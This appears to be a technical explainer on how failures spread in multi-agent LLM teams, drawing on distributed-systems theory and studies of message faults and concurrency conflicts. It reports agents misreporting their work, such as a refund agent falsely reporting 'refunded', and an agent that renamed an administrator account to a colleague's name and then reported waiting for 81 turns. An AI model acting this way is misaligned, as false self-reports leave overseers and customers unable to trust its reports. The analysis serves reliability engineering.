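# Failure propagation in multi-agent LLM systems when agents are wrong about their own past actions

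## What are agent teams, and how do distributed systems describe failure?

An agent team, or multi-agent LLM system, is a group of programs built around large language models (LLMs) that work together on a task. Each program, called an agent, can use tools such as a web browser or a database, and coordinates with the other agents by writing messages to them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the typical example of a research pipeline, in which specialised agents search the literature, summarise it and write code. A customer-service department might run separate agents for first contact, troubleshooting and escalation.

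Agents in a team run separately and work on shared data, so the team can fail in the same ways as any network of computers. One agent may stop while the rest carry on, a message may go missing, or two agents may work from different versions of a file. An agent that is running normally can also give a confident but false report of what it has done, and other agents may then act on that report. Most designs for conventional networks assume this does not happen. The terms for these failures come partly from agent engineering and partly from distributed computing, the older field that studies how separate computers work together.

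### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns input text into output text. Developers make it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model can respond by requesting a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or by writing a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the turn, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

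Engineers call the ordinary software in this loop the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness builds the model's input, calls tools, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. Because the model only requests actions and the harness carries them out, the harness can keep a log of every call and result, and that log does not depend on anything the model writes.

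The message at the end of the turn has no such backing. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates that sentence from the text in its prompt, like all its output, and the loop ends because the model has made no further tool call. Nothing in the loop, as Bolin describes it, checks the sentence against the disk. A self-report is an agent's statement about what it did, saw or checked. Whether the file exists is part of the environment state, which is what is true in the files, databases and services that agents act on, regardless of what any agent writes about them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) similarly separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A misreport is a self-report that the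 environment state or the harness log contradicts, whether or not the agent in any sense believed what it wrote.

An agent has less access to its own past than the word "memory" suggests, because in long conversations it may work from a substitute for its history. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so each one carries the conversation so far and the model works from what it receives. The context window limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary that Codex used as input from then on. The current one relies on an encrypted item that is supposed to preserve the model's understanding of the original exchange. Engineers at Anthropic describe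 an alternative for long-running work, a full reset, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty context and a handoff document that must contain enough state for it to continue.

Agent teams can be organised in several ways. Reid and colleagues describe swarms, in which every agent talks to every other, and looser federations, in which, for example, a finance agent and an IT agent each run their own department and confer when needed. The most important arrangement for this report has a central orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to specialised agents and combines what they report. A handoff is the transfer of work or results from one agent to another, usually as text. The specialists generally cannot see the whole task, and the orchestrator sees only each specialist's closing message unless the harness forwards more. Reid and colleagues add that an agent typically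 accepts flawed input from a peer uncritically, whereas a human colleague might question a dubious result. This is a plausible judgement from a guide for risk managers, not a measurement.

### Fault, error and failure

A distributed system is a set of processes that cooperate by exchanging messages and share neither memory nor a clock. Each process has its own state and has information about the others only through the messages they send. The system can therefore suffer partial failure, in which some parts fail while others keep running with no reliable way to tell which parts have failed.

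The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another system. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to judge where the problem began.

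Wang and colleagues apply the terms fault, error and failure to agents, and one of the runs they describe shows that the three can occur at different points. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, and then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed the administrator's account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague with Alex's name in the greeting, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, so someone who read only the last page of the log would see only an agent waiting for a colleague to answer. Wang and colleagues place the fault at the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The error is then the agent's belief that it had asked Alex, together with the altered account in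 the chat system. The failure came 22 minutes into the run, which ended with nothing copied and the account still under its false name.

Not every error causes a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it in time. If an error in component A affects the service A provides to component B, A has failed. For B, that failure is an external fault, which can produce an error in B and then cause B to fail. This chain is their general account of how failures propagate, and it requires neither malice nor a second malfunction.

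They also define trust as accepted dependence. One measure of A's trust in B is the extent to which A has no means of tolerating B's failures. The trust may be unthinking, or unwilling because A has no alternative. By this measure, an orchestrator that passes on a specialist's report without checking the environment trusts the specialist completely, even if its prompt repeatedly tells it to be careful.

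Distributed-systems researchers sort faults by how badly a faulty process may behave, since a protocol that has to survive only tidy faults can be much cheaper than one that has to survive anything. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993), in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, order the classes roughly as follows:

- Crash: the process halts or loses its internal state. In the mildest variant, fail-stop, it also alerts the others that it has stopped.
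- Omission: the process fails to send a message that it should have sent, or fails to receive one.
- Timing: the process completes its task too early, too late or never.
- Incorrect computation: the process receives correct inputs and produces a wrong result.
- Byzantine: the process may do anything at all, including sending different messages to different receivers.

Each class contains the ones above it, so a crash is also a Byzantine fault. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 puzzle by Lamport and colleagues, in which loyal generals must agree on a plan although some of the generals are traitors. Writers use it in two senses. Barborak and colleagues apply it to every possible fault, while Avižienis and colleagues reserve it for inconsistent failures, in which different users perceive the service differently. An agent that gives the same false account to everyone is Byzantine only in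 the broad sense. It would be Byzantine in the narrow sense too if it equivocated, meaning that it sent conflicting statements about the same matter to different receivers.

Barborak and colleagues note that other processes can detect crash, omission and timing faults because something that should have happened by a certain time has not. A wrong result that arrives on time, as a false report may, can be detected only by examining the data. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish timing failures from content failures, and also separate failures that a system signals to its users from those it does not. The mechanisms that check the service and send these signals can also go wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by failing to signal a real loss of service.

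### How close the correspondence is

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit case for treating agent teams as distributed systems, based on four shared properties. The first is independence. Each agent works from its own local context and sees only part of the task and the team, just as a node (one participating machine or process) works from local memory without a global clock or state. Members of either kind of system may also differ in capability and speed. The second is communication, since agents coordinate through messages, as nodes do through packets, and do not share state directly. The third is concurrency. Several members work at the same time, so one may act on stale information or overwrite another's progress. Conventional systems manage this risk with synchronisation protocols, which are rules about how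 and when nodes exchange updates and commit results. The fourth is fallibility. Agents hallucinate (produce false statements that read like true ones), stall or pass on incorrect outputs, while nodes crash, fall out of sync or return corrupted results.

Mieczkowski and colleagues concede that the comparison between agent teams and distributed systems is imperfect. Nodes communicate through fixed, formally specified protocols, whereas agents write to each other in natural language, which is ambiguous and open to interpretation. Traditional models also tend to assume well-defined ways of failing, but language models can fail semantically and probabilistically, producing a well-formed sentence with the wrong meaning on some runs and not on others. In their view, these mismatches make the comparison more useful because each one shows where new theory is needed.

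That is a fair defence of a research programme, but it is less useful to someone who has to build a reliable team now. Their experiments test how team structure affects speed, cost and conflicts over files. They leave fault tolerance to future work, suggesting redundancy, verification and consensus as topics. So the evidence for the correspondence is strongest on coordination. On fallibility, the correspondence is mostly an analogy, and it pairs hallucination with corrupted results rather too easily. A receiver can often detect a corrupted packet by using its checksum, but a checksum can't show that a sentence which arrived intact is false.

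Wang and colleagues make this point more generally, as one of three classical problems that take a new form with agents. First, integrity checks confirm that nobody has altered a stored item, but a note can remain in memory exactly as the agent saved it and still be false, because its truth depends on its source and meaning. Second, conventional systems make a retry safe by attaching a key to the request, so that the receiver recognises the repeat and does not act twice. An agent's model generates the request anew each time, and the second version may differ so much that the key no longer matches. Third, agents act on services that they do not control. Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state does not undo its effects on those services, and agent frameworks often keep no record of which effects have already occurred.

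### One refund, four runs

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop for a 40-dollar refund. The shop's orchestrator asks a refund agent to repay her and, after the refund agent replies, asks a mail agent to send her a confirmation. The refund agent has a tool that calls an outside payment service. Service is correct, in Avižienis and colleagues' sense, if the customer receives the 40 dollars once and a true message about the refund.

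In the crash run, the refund agent's process dies before it calls the payment service, so no money moves and the orchestrator gets no reply. If the harness detected the dead process and notified the orchestrator, this would be the fail-stop variant, which is much easier to handle.

In the timeout run, the refund agent makes the call and the payment service moves the money, but the service's reply does not arrive within the time limit. The harness returns a timeout error, which the agent reports to the orchestrator. The report is true, but the orchestrator still cannot tell whether the refund went through. If the agent had reported a failed refund instead of a timeout, it would have made a false claim about an outcome it did not know, and an orchestrator that believed it might well have ordered a second payment.

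In the lost-reply run, the payment succeeds, the harness log records the success, and the agent writes "refunded", but the connection drops and the message never reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator can't distinguish this from the crash run, because in both it sent a request and got no reply. Sending the refund agent out again would be right in the crash run, where the shop still owes the customer 40 dollars, but in the lost-reply run the shop has already paid her and would lose another 40 dollars.

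In the false-success run, the refund agent replies "refunded" even though the payment call returned an error or the agent never made the call. The reply is prompt, clear and in the expected form, but the payment service has no record of a transfer and the harness log contains no successful call. A false success is a report that a task is complete when it is not. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with another example, in which a travel-support agent confirms that it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking while the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

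In the crash, timeout and lost-reply runs, the orchestrator lacks information, and an error message or an expired timer signals this. It can then wait, ask again or look up the payment. In the false-success run, the orchestrator has wrong information and no such signal, because the reply arrives before the timer expires. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this is a content failure without a signal. The signal is missing for a reason particular to agents. No separate mechanism checks the refund and raises an alarm. The refund agent's message is both the result of its work and the only evidence about that result, so if the agent is wrong about what it did, the evidence is wrong too.

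Test designers can get around this because they have access to the records. Anthropic's post on evaluations includes a sample test for a support agent that handles a refund. One of its checks requires the refund's status to be "processed" in the environment, whatever the transcript contains, so the false-success run would fail. An orchestrator in a live system may not have access to the records, or may not be instructed to check them.

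The refund agent's failure then spreads along the chain that Avižienis and colleagues describe. It reaches the orchestrator as an external fault and becomes an error in the orchestrator's state, which now counts the refund as done. The orchestrator passes this error on in its instruction to the mail agent. The mail agent follows the instruction accurately and writes a polite email telling the customer that her money is on its way. Every component except the refund agent has worked as its designers intended. The customer will probably be the first to notice the problem, some days later, when she checks her bank statement.

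## What happens when an agent stops or a message is lost?

An orchestrator that requests a 40-dollar refund for a customer and gets no reply can't tell whether the refund was made. *A Note on Distributed Computing*, by Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems (1994), explains why better code inside the orchestrator cannot remove this uncertainty. The paper argues against software that makes a call to a distant machine look exactly like a call within one program.

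On a single machine, they point out, a failure either takes down everything that was working together or leaves an operating system running that can detect it and inform the rest. A network has no such central component, which is why it suffers partial failure, and a broken link looks the same to the caller as a dead machine at the far end. For the refund, silence has at least five explanations:

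| What happened | Has the money moved? | What the orchestrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the refund agent | No | Send it again |
| The refund agent stopped before it called the payment service | No | Send it again |
| The refund agent stopped after the call went through | Yes | Count the refund as done |
| The reply never reached the orchestrator | Yes | Count the refund as done |
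| The refund agent is still working | Perhaps | Wait |

Waldo and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to be part of the interface, the set of operations that one component offers to another. The interface should report the cause of a failure whenever possible and otherwise provide a way to reconstruct a reasonable state. In the example, that would be an operation for asking the payment service whether a refund on this order has gone through.

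How much of this applies to an agent team depends on where the agents run. A harness that runs every agent on one machine is in much the same position as Waldo's operating system and can report a dead process to the orchestrator. It can't detect failures in the same way in the payment service or in agents that run on other machines.

### Why more confirmations do not help

The two generals puzzle, which *Common knowledge revisited* credits to Gray in 1978, shows the limit of having two sides confirm everything. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills above a common enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack if no message gets through.

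1. General A sends a messenger with the words "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether he arrived, so A cannot safely attack yet.
2. The messenger arrives. General B now has the plan, but B also knows that A is waiting for confirmation and may stay put without it. B sends an acknowledgement.
3. The acknowledgement arrives, so A knows that B has the plan. B, however, cannot tell whether the acknowledgement got through. For all B knows, A is still waiting, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement.
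4. The same doubt attaches to that message and to every later one, because whoever sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that each further pair of acknowledgements adds one more level of "A knows that B knows". The generals never reach common knowledge, in which both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

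No other exchange of messages solves this problem. Suppose that some protocol works, and take the run that ends in an attack after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also have attacked if the enemy had captured the messenger. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the receiver would have attacked in that case too. That run ends in an attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the shortest. The only remaining case is an attack after no messages at all, which the generals have excluded. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, show more generally that a correct protocol lets the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge, and that they cannot attain common knowledge over such a channel. Dahlin,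 in lecture notes for a systems course, adds that this holds even if every message gets through and no machine crashes, because messages could still have been lost.

The result is about certainty that agents will act together, which many tasks don't require. The customer has to get her refund once, but the orchestrator and the refund agent don't have to act at the same moment. If repeated requests do no harm, an orchestrator that keeps asking until it gets an answer will very probably achieve this. The puzzle matters more when two agents each hold half of something irreversible, such as when one cancels a traveller's old flight while the other buys the new one. However many confirmations they exchange, one of them has to act first and take some risk.

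### What one silent stop can do to agreement

The generals' difficulty comes from a channel that loses messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, found a related difficulty that arises even when the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. In their model, messages may take any length of time and arrive out of order, and at most one process may stop, without warning. The processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect that another has stopped, so they cannot tell a stopped process from a very slow one.

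Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and the group has to settle on one value. All processes that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always chooses 0. The theorem is that no protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions, because any protocol that never produces conflicting decisions has a possible run in which no process ever decides.

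The proof relies on undecided states, from which the group could still end up at either value. Fischer and colleagues first show that a protocol meeting all the requirements must have an undecided starting state. If it had none, every combination of starting values would fix the outcome in advance. When the combinations are arranged so that neighbours differ in one process's value, a combination that leads to 0 must be next to one that leads to 1. If the process whose value differs is silent from the start, the other processes cannot tell the two combinations apart. They therefore reach the same decision in both, but the two combinations were supposed to lead to different outcomes.

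They then show that an undecided group can stay undecided. Whichever message is due next, there is some order of events in which it arrives and both outcomes remain possible. Otherwise the outcome would depend on a step by one particular process. That process might have stopped, so the rest must be able to decide without it. But it might only be slow, and its late step could still commit the group to either value after the others had decided. An unlucky order of deliveries can therefore delay the decision forever. In the endless run they construct, every message arrives and no process stops.

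The theorem rules out a guarantee that a protocol will finish. It doesn't imply that groups usually fail to agree or that they will reach conflicting decisions, since a protocol can avoid conflict if it is allowed to hang sometimes. Fischer and colleagues write that their result does not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice. They see it as a reason to add realistic assumptions about timing or to require less, for instance a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run. The practical concern for engineers is what the paper calls a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one unreachable participant can hold up all the others. In the paper's model, every protocol for jointly committing a transaction has such a window. So does an orchestrator that waits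 for a report from each of its agents without setting a timer.

### Timeouts, retries and keys

A timeout shows only that the caller stopped waiting, not what went wrong. If the limit is short, the caller will repeat work that is still in progress, and if it is long, everything that depends on the answer stalls. Waldo and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in NFS, Sun's network file system. Under one setting, programs received an error when a file server didn't respond, and programs that didn't allow for such errors could easily corrupt their files. Administrators tried tuning the time limits and the number of retries, without success. Under the other setting, programs hung until the server came back, so one crashed server could freeze many workstations. By 1994 the second setting was almost universal.

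The right time limit is harder to choose for agents because their normal running time varies so much. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed a single message between two agents by one second. This lengthened runs of a two-agent demonstration by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a system whose agents design, write and test software by chatting, the average increase was 59.2 seconds and the median 6.6. The average is so much higher because of a few very long runs, and some of their extra length may have little to do with the delay, since the same task unfolds differently each time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, delayed requests between agents by about 15 seconds in five applications. The measured difference from an undisturbed run ranged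 from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer, because the receiving agent's own work took a variable time. Someone reading the complete record afterwards could easily miss the delay, and an orchestrator still waiting for the answer has much less information.

The usual response to an expired timer is to try again, which can duplicate work. Waldo and colleagues describe a programmer whose application puts work requests into a queue and crashes whenever the queue is slow to respond. He changes it to retry until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some requests are now processed two, three or four times. He blames the queue's vendor, but the queue cannot distinguish a repeated request from two separate, identical ones unless each request carries an identifier.

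Some operations need no identifier because they are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Marking an order as "refunded" is idempotent, while transferring 40 dollars is not. Even an idempotent operation can cause trouble if somebody else acts between the two attempts. In another of Waldo and colleagues' examples, a client removes a name from a directory but loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. Another client then adds the same name, and when the first client retries, it deletes the new entry.

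For operations such as payments, the standard remedy is an idempotency key:

1. Before the first attempt, the caller creates an identifier for the intended action and saves it.
2. The caller sends the key with the request.
3. The receiver looks the key up. If it is new, the receiver performs the action and stores the key with the result, as one indivisible step.
4. On a retry the caller sends the same key. The receiver finds it and returns the stored result without acting again.

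If storing the key were a separate step, a crash between paying and recording would bring the original uncertainty back inside the payment service.

Some software skips the first step and computes the key from the request itself, as a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text changes. This works for a conventional program because a retry sends the same bytes. Waldo and colleagues advise designers to ask what happens if a client repeats an operation "with the exact same parameters", but an agent often changes them. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent's model writes each tool call afresh, so the first call may give the reason for the refund as "item arrived damaged" and the second as "customer reports damage on delivery". The second text produces a different key, so the payment service finds no match and issues another refund, and the customer gets 80 dollars.

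A retry by the harness doesn't have this problem, since the harness can resend the stored call unchanged. The problem arises when the model receives a timeout error and decides to call the tool again, though it may instead invent a result for the failed call. It is safer for the harness to derive the key from something the model does not write, such as the step number in the task. A key made from the order number and amount would also be stable, but it would block a legitimate second refund of 40 dollars on the same order. Asking the model to remember the key is less reliable, because the model can miscopy it and compaction can drop it. The key also has to outlive the agent, since a replacement agent, or one restored from an earlier checkpoint, will need it to look up the same payment.

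### What happened when researchers broke the messages

In *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report what they believe is the first empirical study dedicated to communication faults in agent teams. They gave 100 tasks to teams built with AutoGen, a framework for connecting agents. The tasks involved a web shop, its administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, software repositories and a simulated company. They used three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Software intercepted messages after the sender wrote them and before the receiver read them.

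Zhou and colleagues distinguish four points at which a message can go wrong:

- I1, where a controller hands the task to the first agent. They injected nothing here, since a fault could keep the team from starting at all.
- I2, the requests for action, which carry instructions or tool requests.
- I3, the observations, which bring back results from tools and the environment.
- I4, the evidence handoffs, in which an agent that has done the work passes its results to a verifier or to the agent that decides.

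The teams used three layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to a decision agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates to the worker and judges what comes back. The flat layout is the sequential chain plus a second branch that carries the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent.

Across 3,600 runs with disturbances lower down in the network, the symptom did not reliably identify the cause, which is Waldo and colleagues' point. Timeouts arose from packet loss, irregular delays, temporary partitions, reset connections and several other sources. A fixed delay showed up as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Duplicated network packets never appeared to the agents as duplicate requests, but duplicates created by retries always did.

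The main experiment ran every combination of task, model and layout three times under each of seven conditions, one undisturbed and six with a fault. One fault suppressed the request at I2. The other five affected the handoff at I4, where the message was lost, missed its deadline, lacked required content, had altered content, or was replaced by an outdated one. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target. The total was more than 29,000 executions, including further runs at I3, the network tests and a study of protections.

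Of the 15,882 applied faults, 89.4% had a recorded effect on the team's later work and 80.2% ended in task failure. Task success was 53.0% for the flat layout, 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one, so the 80.2% averages two layouts that nearly always failed with one that failed about half the time. It also covers only runs where a fault was applied, mostly at the last handoff, where the sequential and hierarchical layouts have no way around it. The experiment didn't measure how often messages go wrong in deployed systems. The scoring was also strict enough that, for some tasks, a run could produce the right answer and still fail because the expected evidence hadn't reached the decision.

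Many failures were loud, in that something rejected the message or stopped the run when the fault struck. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run carried on without any immediate signal and failed later. They had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, roughly two thirds of the total, and 1,722 of those, or 20.7%, were silent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
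|---|---|
| Required content missing (I4) | 76.2% |
| Content altered (I4) | 26.3% |
| Outdated message delivered (I4) | 10.0% |
| Request never delivered (I2) | 2.3% |
| Handoff never delivered (I4) | 0% |
| Deadline missed (I4) | 0% |

The pattern fits Barborak and colleagues' distinction between a missing message and a wrong one that arrives on time. Well-formed messages with part of their content missing account for 69.6% of all silent failures. In one forum task, the worker's evidence reached the verifier without three required fields, and the verifier accepted it although the test's rules called for rejection. The answer happened to be correct, but nothing the verifier had received supported it.

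### Why a second path helped, and when it did not

The flat layout helped almost only at I4. When the handoff there was lost, flat teams succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than teams in the other two layouts, and when its content was altered, 41 to 42 points more often. At I2 and I3 the difference stayed below 0.7 points. The bypass branches off after the worker has produced its evidence and carries a copy from before the interception. If the request to the worker is lost, the worker produces no evidence and both branches are empty. If a tool result is lost, both branches lack it.

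Teams without a bypass could sometimes recover by looking again, provided the lost information was still available somewhere. On the administration pages the worker reads tables in a loop, so a table lost at I3 may turn up in a later reading. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 such runs with the DeepSeek model in the sequential and hierarchical layouts. A later table arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. By I4 the loop has ended, and none of the matched runs made another tool call or succeeded. On a common set of runs, changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while changing to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. All three models were fairly small or inexpensive, however, and the strongest current ones might do better at questioning incomplete evidence.

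The bypass also did little to reduce silent failures. Their rate per run was 17.6% in the sequential layout and 16.6% in the flat one. Because the flat layout removed most of the loud failures, silent ones made up 51.6% of the failures that remained.

Zhou and colleagues tested two protections in a study of 1,098 runs. Execution-side protection resubmits requests that got no response and suppresses duplicates. Evidence protection checks that a message contains what the task requires and, if it doesn't, fetches the information again. Of the 106 failures without protection, execution-side protection recovered 67.9% and evidence protection recovered the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Execution-side protection raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or arrived twice. Evidence protection raised it from 55.6% to 100% when messages were incomplete, and from 50.0% to 100% when the fault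 had corrupted an identity in the message. These perfect scores come from a narrow set of tests. In a follow-up on forum tasks, evidence protection raised success to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

Both the bypass and the protections depend on an uncorrupted source of evidence. In a further test with 18 runs per condition, the combined protections rescued all 18 sequential runs when only the first handoff was corrupted. When the recovery messages were corrupted too, the protections rescued none of the sequential runs, though the flat teams still succeeded through their bypass. When every path that carried evidence was corrupted, no team in either layout succeeded. Zhou and colleagues note that forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence does not help, but a fresh reading from the environment can.

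In all of these experiments, the fault entered after the sender had finished writing. Zhou and colleagues deliberately exclude errors that come from a model's own reasoning, and the bypass works because the worker's original evidence was sound. If the worker had misreported, both branches would have carried the same false report, and a resubmission would have delivered it again. In the false-success run of the refund example, no timer expires, so no retry begins. The idempotency key doesn't help either, because it only prevents a second payment and the shop has not yet made the first.

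## What happens when agents work from different versions of the shared state?

Two agents can do incompatible work even when every message arrives and every agent keeps running, because one may have read a file, plan or task list that the other has since changed. Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, since many users update the same records at once, and their methods are called concurrency control. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are concurrency failures.

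### Stale reads, lost updates and isolation

A stale read occurs when an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, agent A reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a feature that calls one of them. While A is still generating the code, agent B tidies the helper file and renames that function. A then saves its feature, which calls a function that no longer exists, so the program is broken even though each agent did its own task correctly.

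A lost update occurs when one agent's write wipes out another's:

1. Agents A and B both read version 1 of the helper file.
2. A speeds up one function and saves the file as version 2.
3. B, still working from version 1, fixes a bug in a different function and saves version 3, which contains the bug fix and A's old, slow function.

Neither agent gets an error. If A reports that it has sped up the function, the harness log shows A's edit, but the file no longer contains the change. A lost update can therefore make an accurate report look false to anyone who checks only the file.

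Both anomalies violate isolation. In the strict sense, a team has isolation if the agents' overlapping work ends in a result that they could also have reached by working one after another in some order. Suppose a travel plan has 400 dollars left in its budget. Agent A reads the plan and adds a hotel for 300 dollars, while agent B reads the same plan and adds a flight for 300 dollars on another line. Both lines survive, so no update is lost, but the plan is now 200 dollars over budget. If the agents had taken turns, the second would have seen that only 100 dollars remained. Databases also offer weaker grades of isolation, which let more work overlap but allow some of these anomalies. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents editing a shared codebase may need strict isolation, while agents in a debate, each working on its own arguments, could use a weaker grade.

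Messages can go stale as well. In what Yang and colleagues call a stale correction, agent A sends everyone a plan, B sends a correction, and C starts carrying out the original plan before the correction reaches it. Resending the correction would not help, since C has already begun. Yang and colleagues count an agent's mailbox as shared state because other agents can write to it while its owner is working.

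Agents are more exposed to these conflicts than conventional programs because they take so long between reading and writing. A database transaction may finish in microseconds, while a model can spend seconds or minutes generating text before its next tool call. Other agents may change the same file several times in that time.

### What happens when agents divide the work themselves

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested how much damage such conflicts do. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams worked on a maths library, a data analysis or a program that draws an image, each split into twenty programming subtasks with their own test files. Eighteen of the subtasks were independent of one another in the most parallel version, and sixteen were interdependent in the most serial version.

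In the first experiment, the researchers assigned subtasks to agents in advance to test whether teams follow Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when several workers share it. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel on *s* workers, the speedup is at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For five agents, the limit is about 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 at 50% and 1.2 at 20%. Tasks with more parallel work gained more from extra agents, but even these fell short of the limit, mainly in the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams.

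In the second experiment, agents chose their own subtasks and coordinated by message. Some edited the same file at the same moment and silently overwrote each other's work (a lost update), some replaced files that teammates had finished in earlier rounds, and some started subtasks before anyone had written the code they depended on. The self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with pre-assigned work. Their median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36, so a typical self-organising team took longer than one agent working alone. They also sent more messages and had more rounds where they communicated without completing anything.

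The count of 19 failures covers tests that failed along the way, so it isn't a count of faults in the finished program. The comparison also favours pre-assignment because the researchers specified the dependencies between subtasks themselves, whereas an orchestrator agent would have to discover them and might divide the work badly. Agents with fixed assignments also couldn't take over from a slow teammate, and the slowest agent in a round lagged the average by a median of 2.64 seconds, against 1.42 in the self-organising teams. On the serial tasks, pre-assigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

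### How common these conflicts are

Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies to argue that concurrency causes a substantial share of all team failures. One study attributed 36.9% of failures to misalignment between agents, which Yang and colleagues trace to stale reads and inconsistent state. Another attributed 37.2% to agents submitting their answers too early, which they trace to missing synchronisation. But the studies counted symptoms, and Yang and colleagues inferred these causes. Misalignment could equally include an agent that received an up-to-date message and ignored it. Yang and colleagues also observe that current benchmarks cannot separate failures of concurrency from failures of ability, which is a good reason to treat these percentages as upper limits on the share caused by concurrency.

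Reports from developers give a different kind of evidence. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected all 22,848 closed issues (bug reports, questions and requests) that 21 open-source projects, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and CrewAI, had received by November 2025. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, and the researchers read these and kept 944.

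Memory and state management accounted for 14.7% of the 944, second to orchestration and execution at 22.0%. Its two most frequent types were context loss (42 reports) and state inconsistency (36). In context loss, agents fail to keep or retrieve shared information. One developer complained that "team shared context is lost whenever moving on to subsequent agent". In state inconsistency, agents see different versions of the same state. For example, a developer found that the second agent in a sequence often couldn't see what the previous agent had stored.

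Together these two types make up about 8% of the sample, but that isn't the rate at which running teams have such conflicts. The classification puts some related problems under orchestration, which has its own context loss type for instructions that don't reach the next agent and another type for interleaved events from parallel agents. But some of the 78 reports probably describe ordinary bugs in a framework's storage code, which would occur however carefully the agents took turns. Developers also report only what they notice, and a lost update that raises no error is easy to miss.

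### Giving each file one writer

The simplest remedy is to let only one agent change each file. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the guide to an experimental feature that runs several coding agents together, warns that two agents editing the same file leads to overwrites. It advises users to give each agent a different set of files.

That advice assumes the work can be divided. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge job, and the agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. The team made no more progress than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the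 kernel's files in each run and leaving a random remainder to the new compiler, so that each agent could work on different bugs in different files.

Allowing only a single writer per file prevents lost updates but not stale reads. In Yang and colleagues' renamed-function example, only agent B wrote to the helper file and only agent A wrote the new feature.

### Locks

A lock reserves a resource for one agent until the agent releases it. If an agent locks a file before reading it and keeps the lock until it has written, no other agent can change the file in between. Other agents that need the file may have to wait minutes, because the agent holds the lock while its model generates text.

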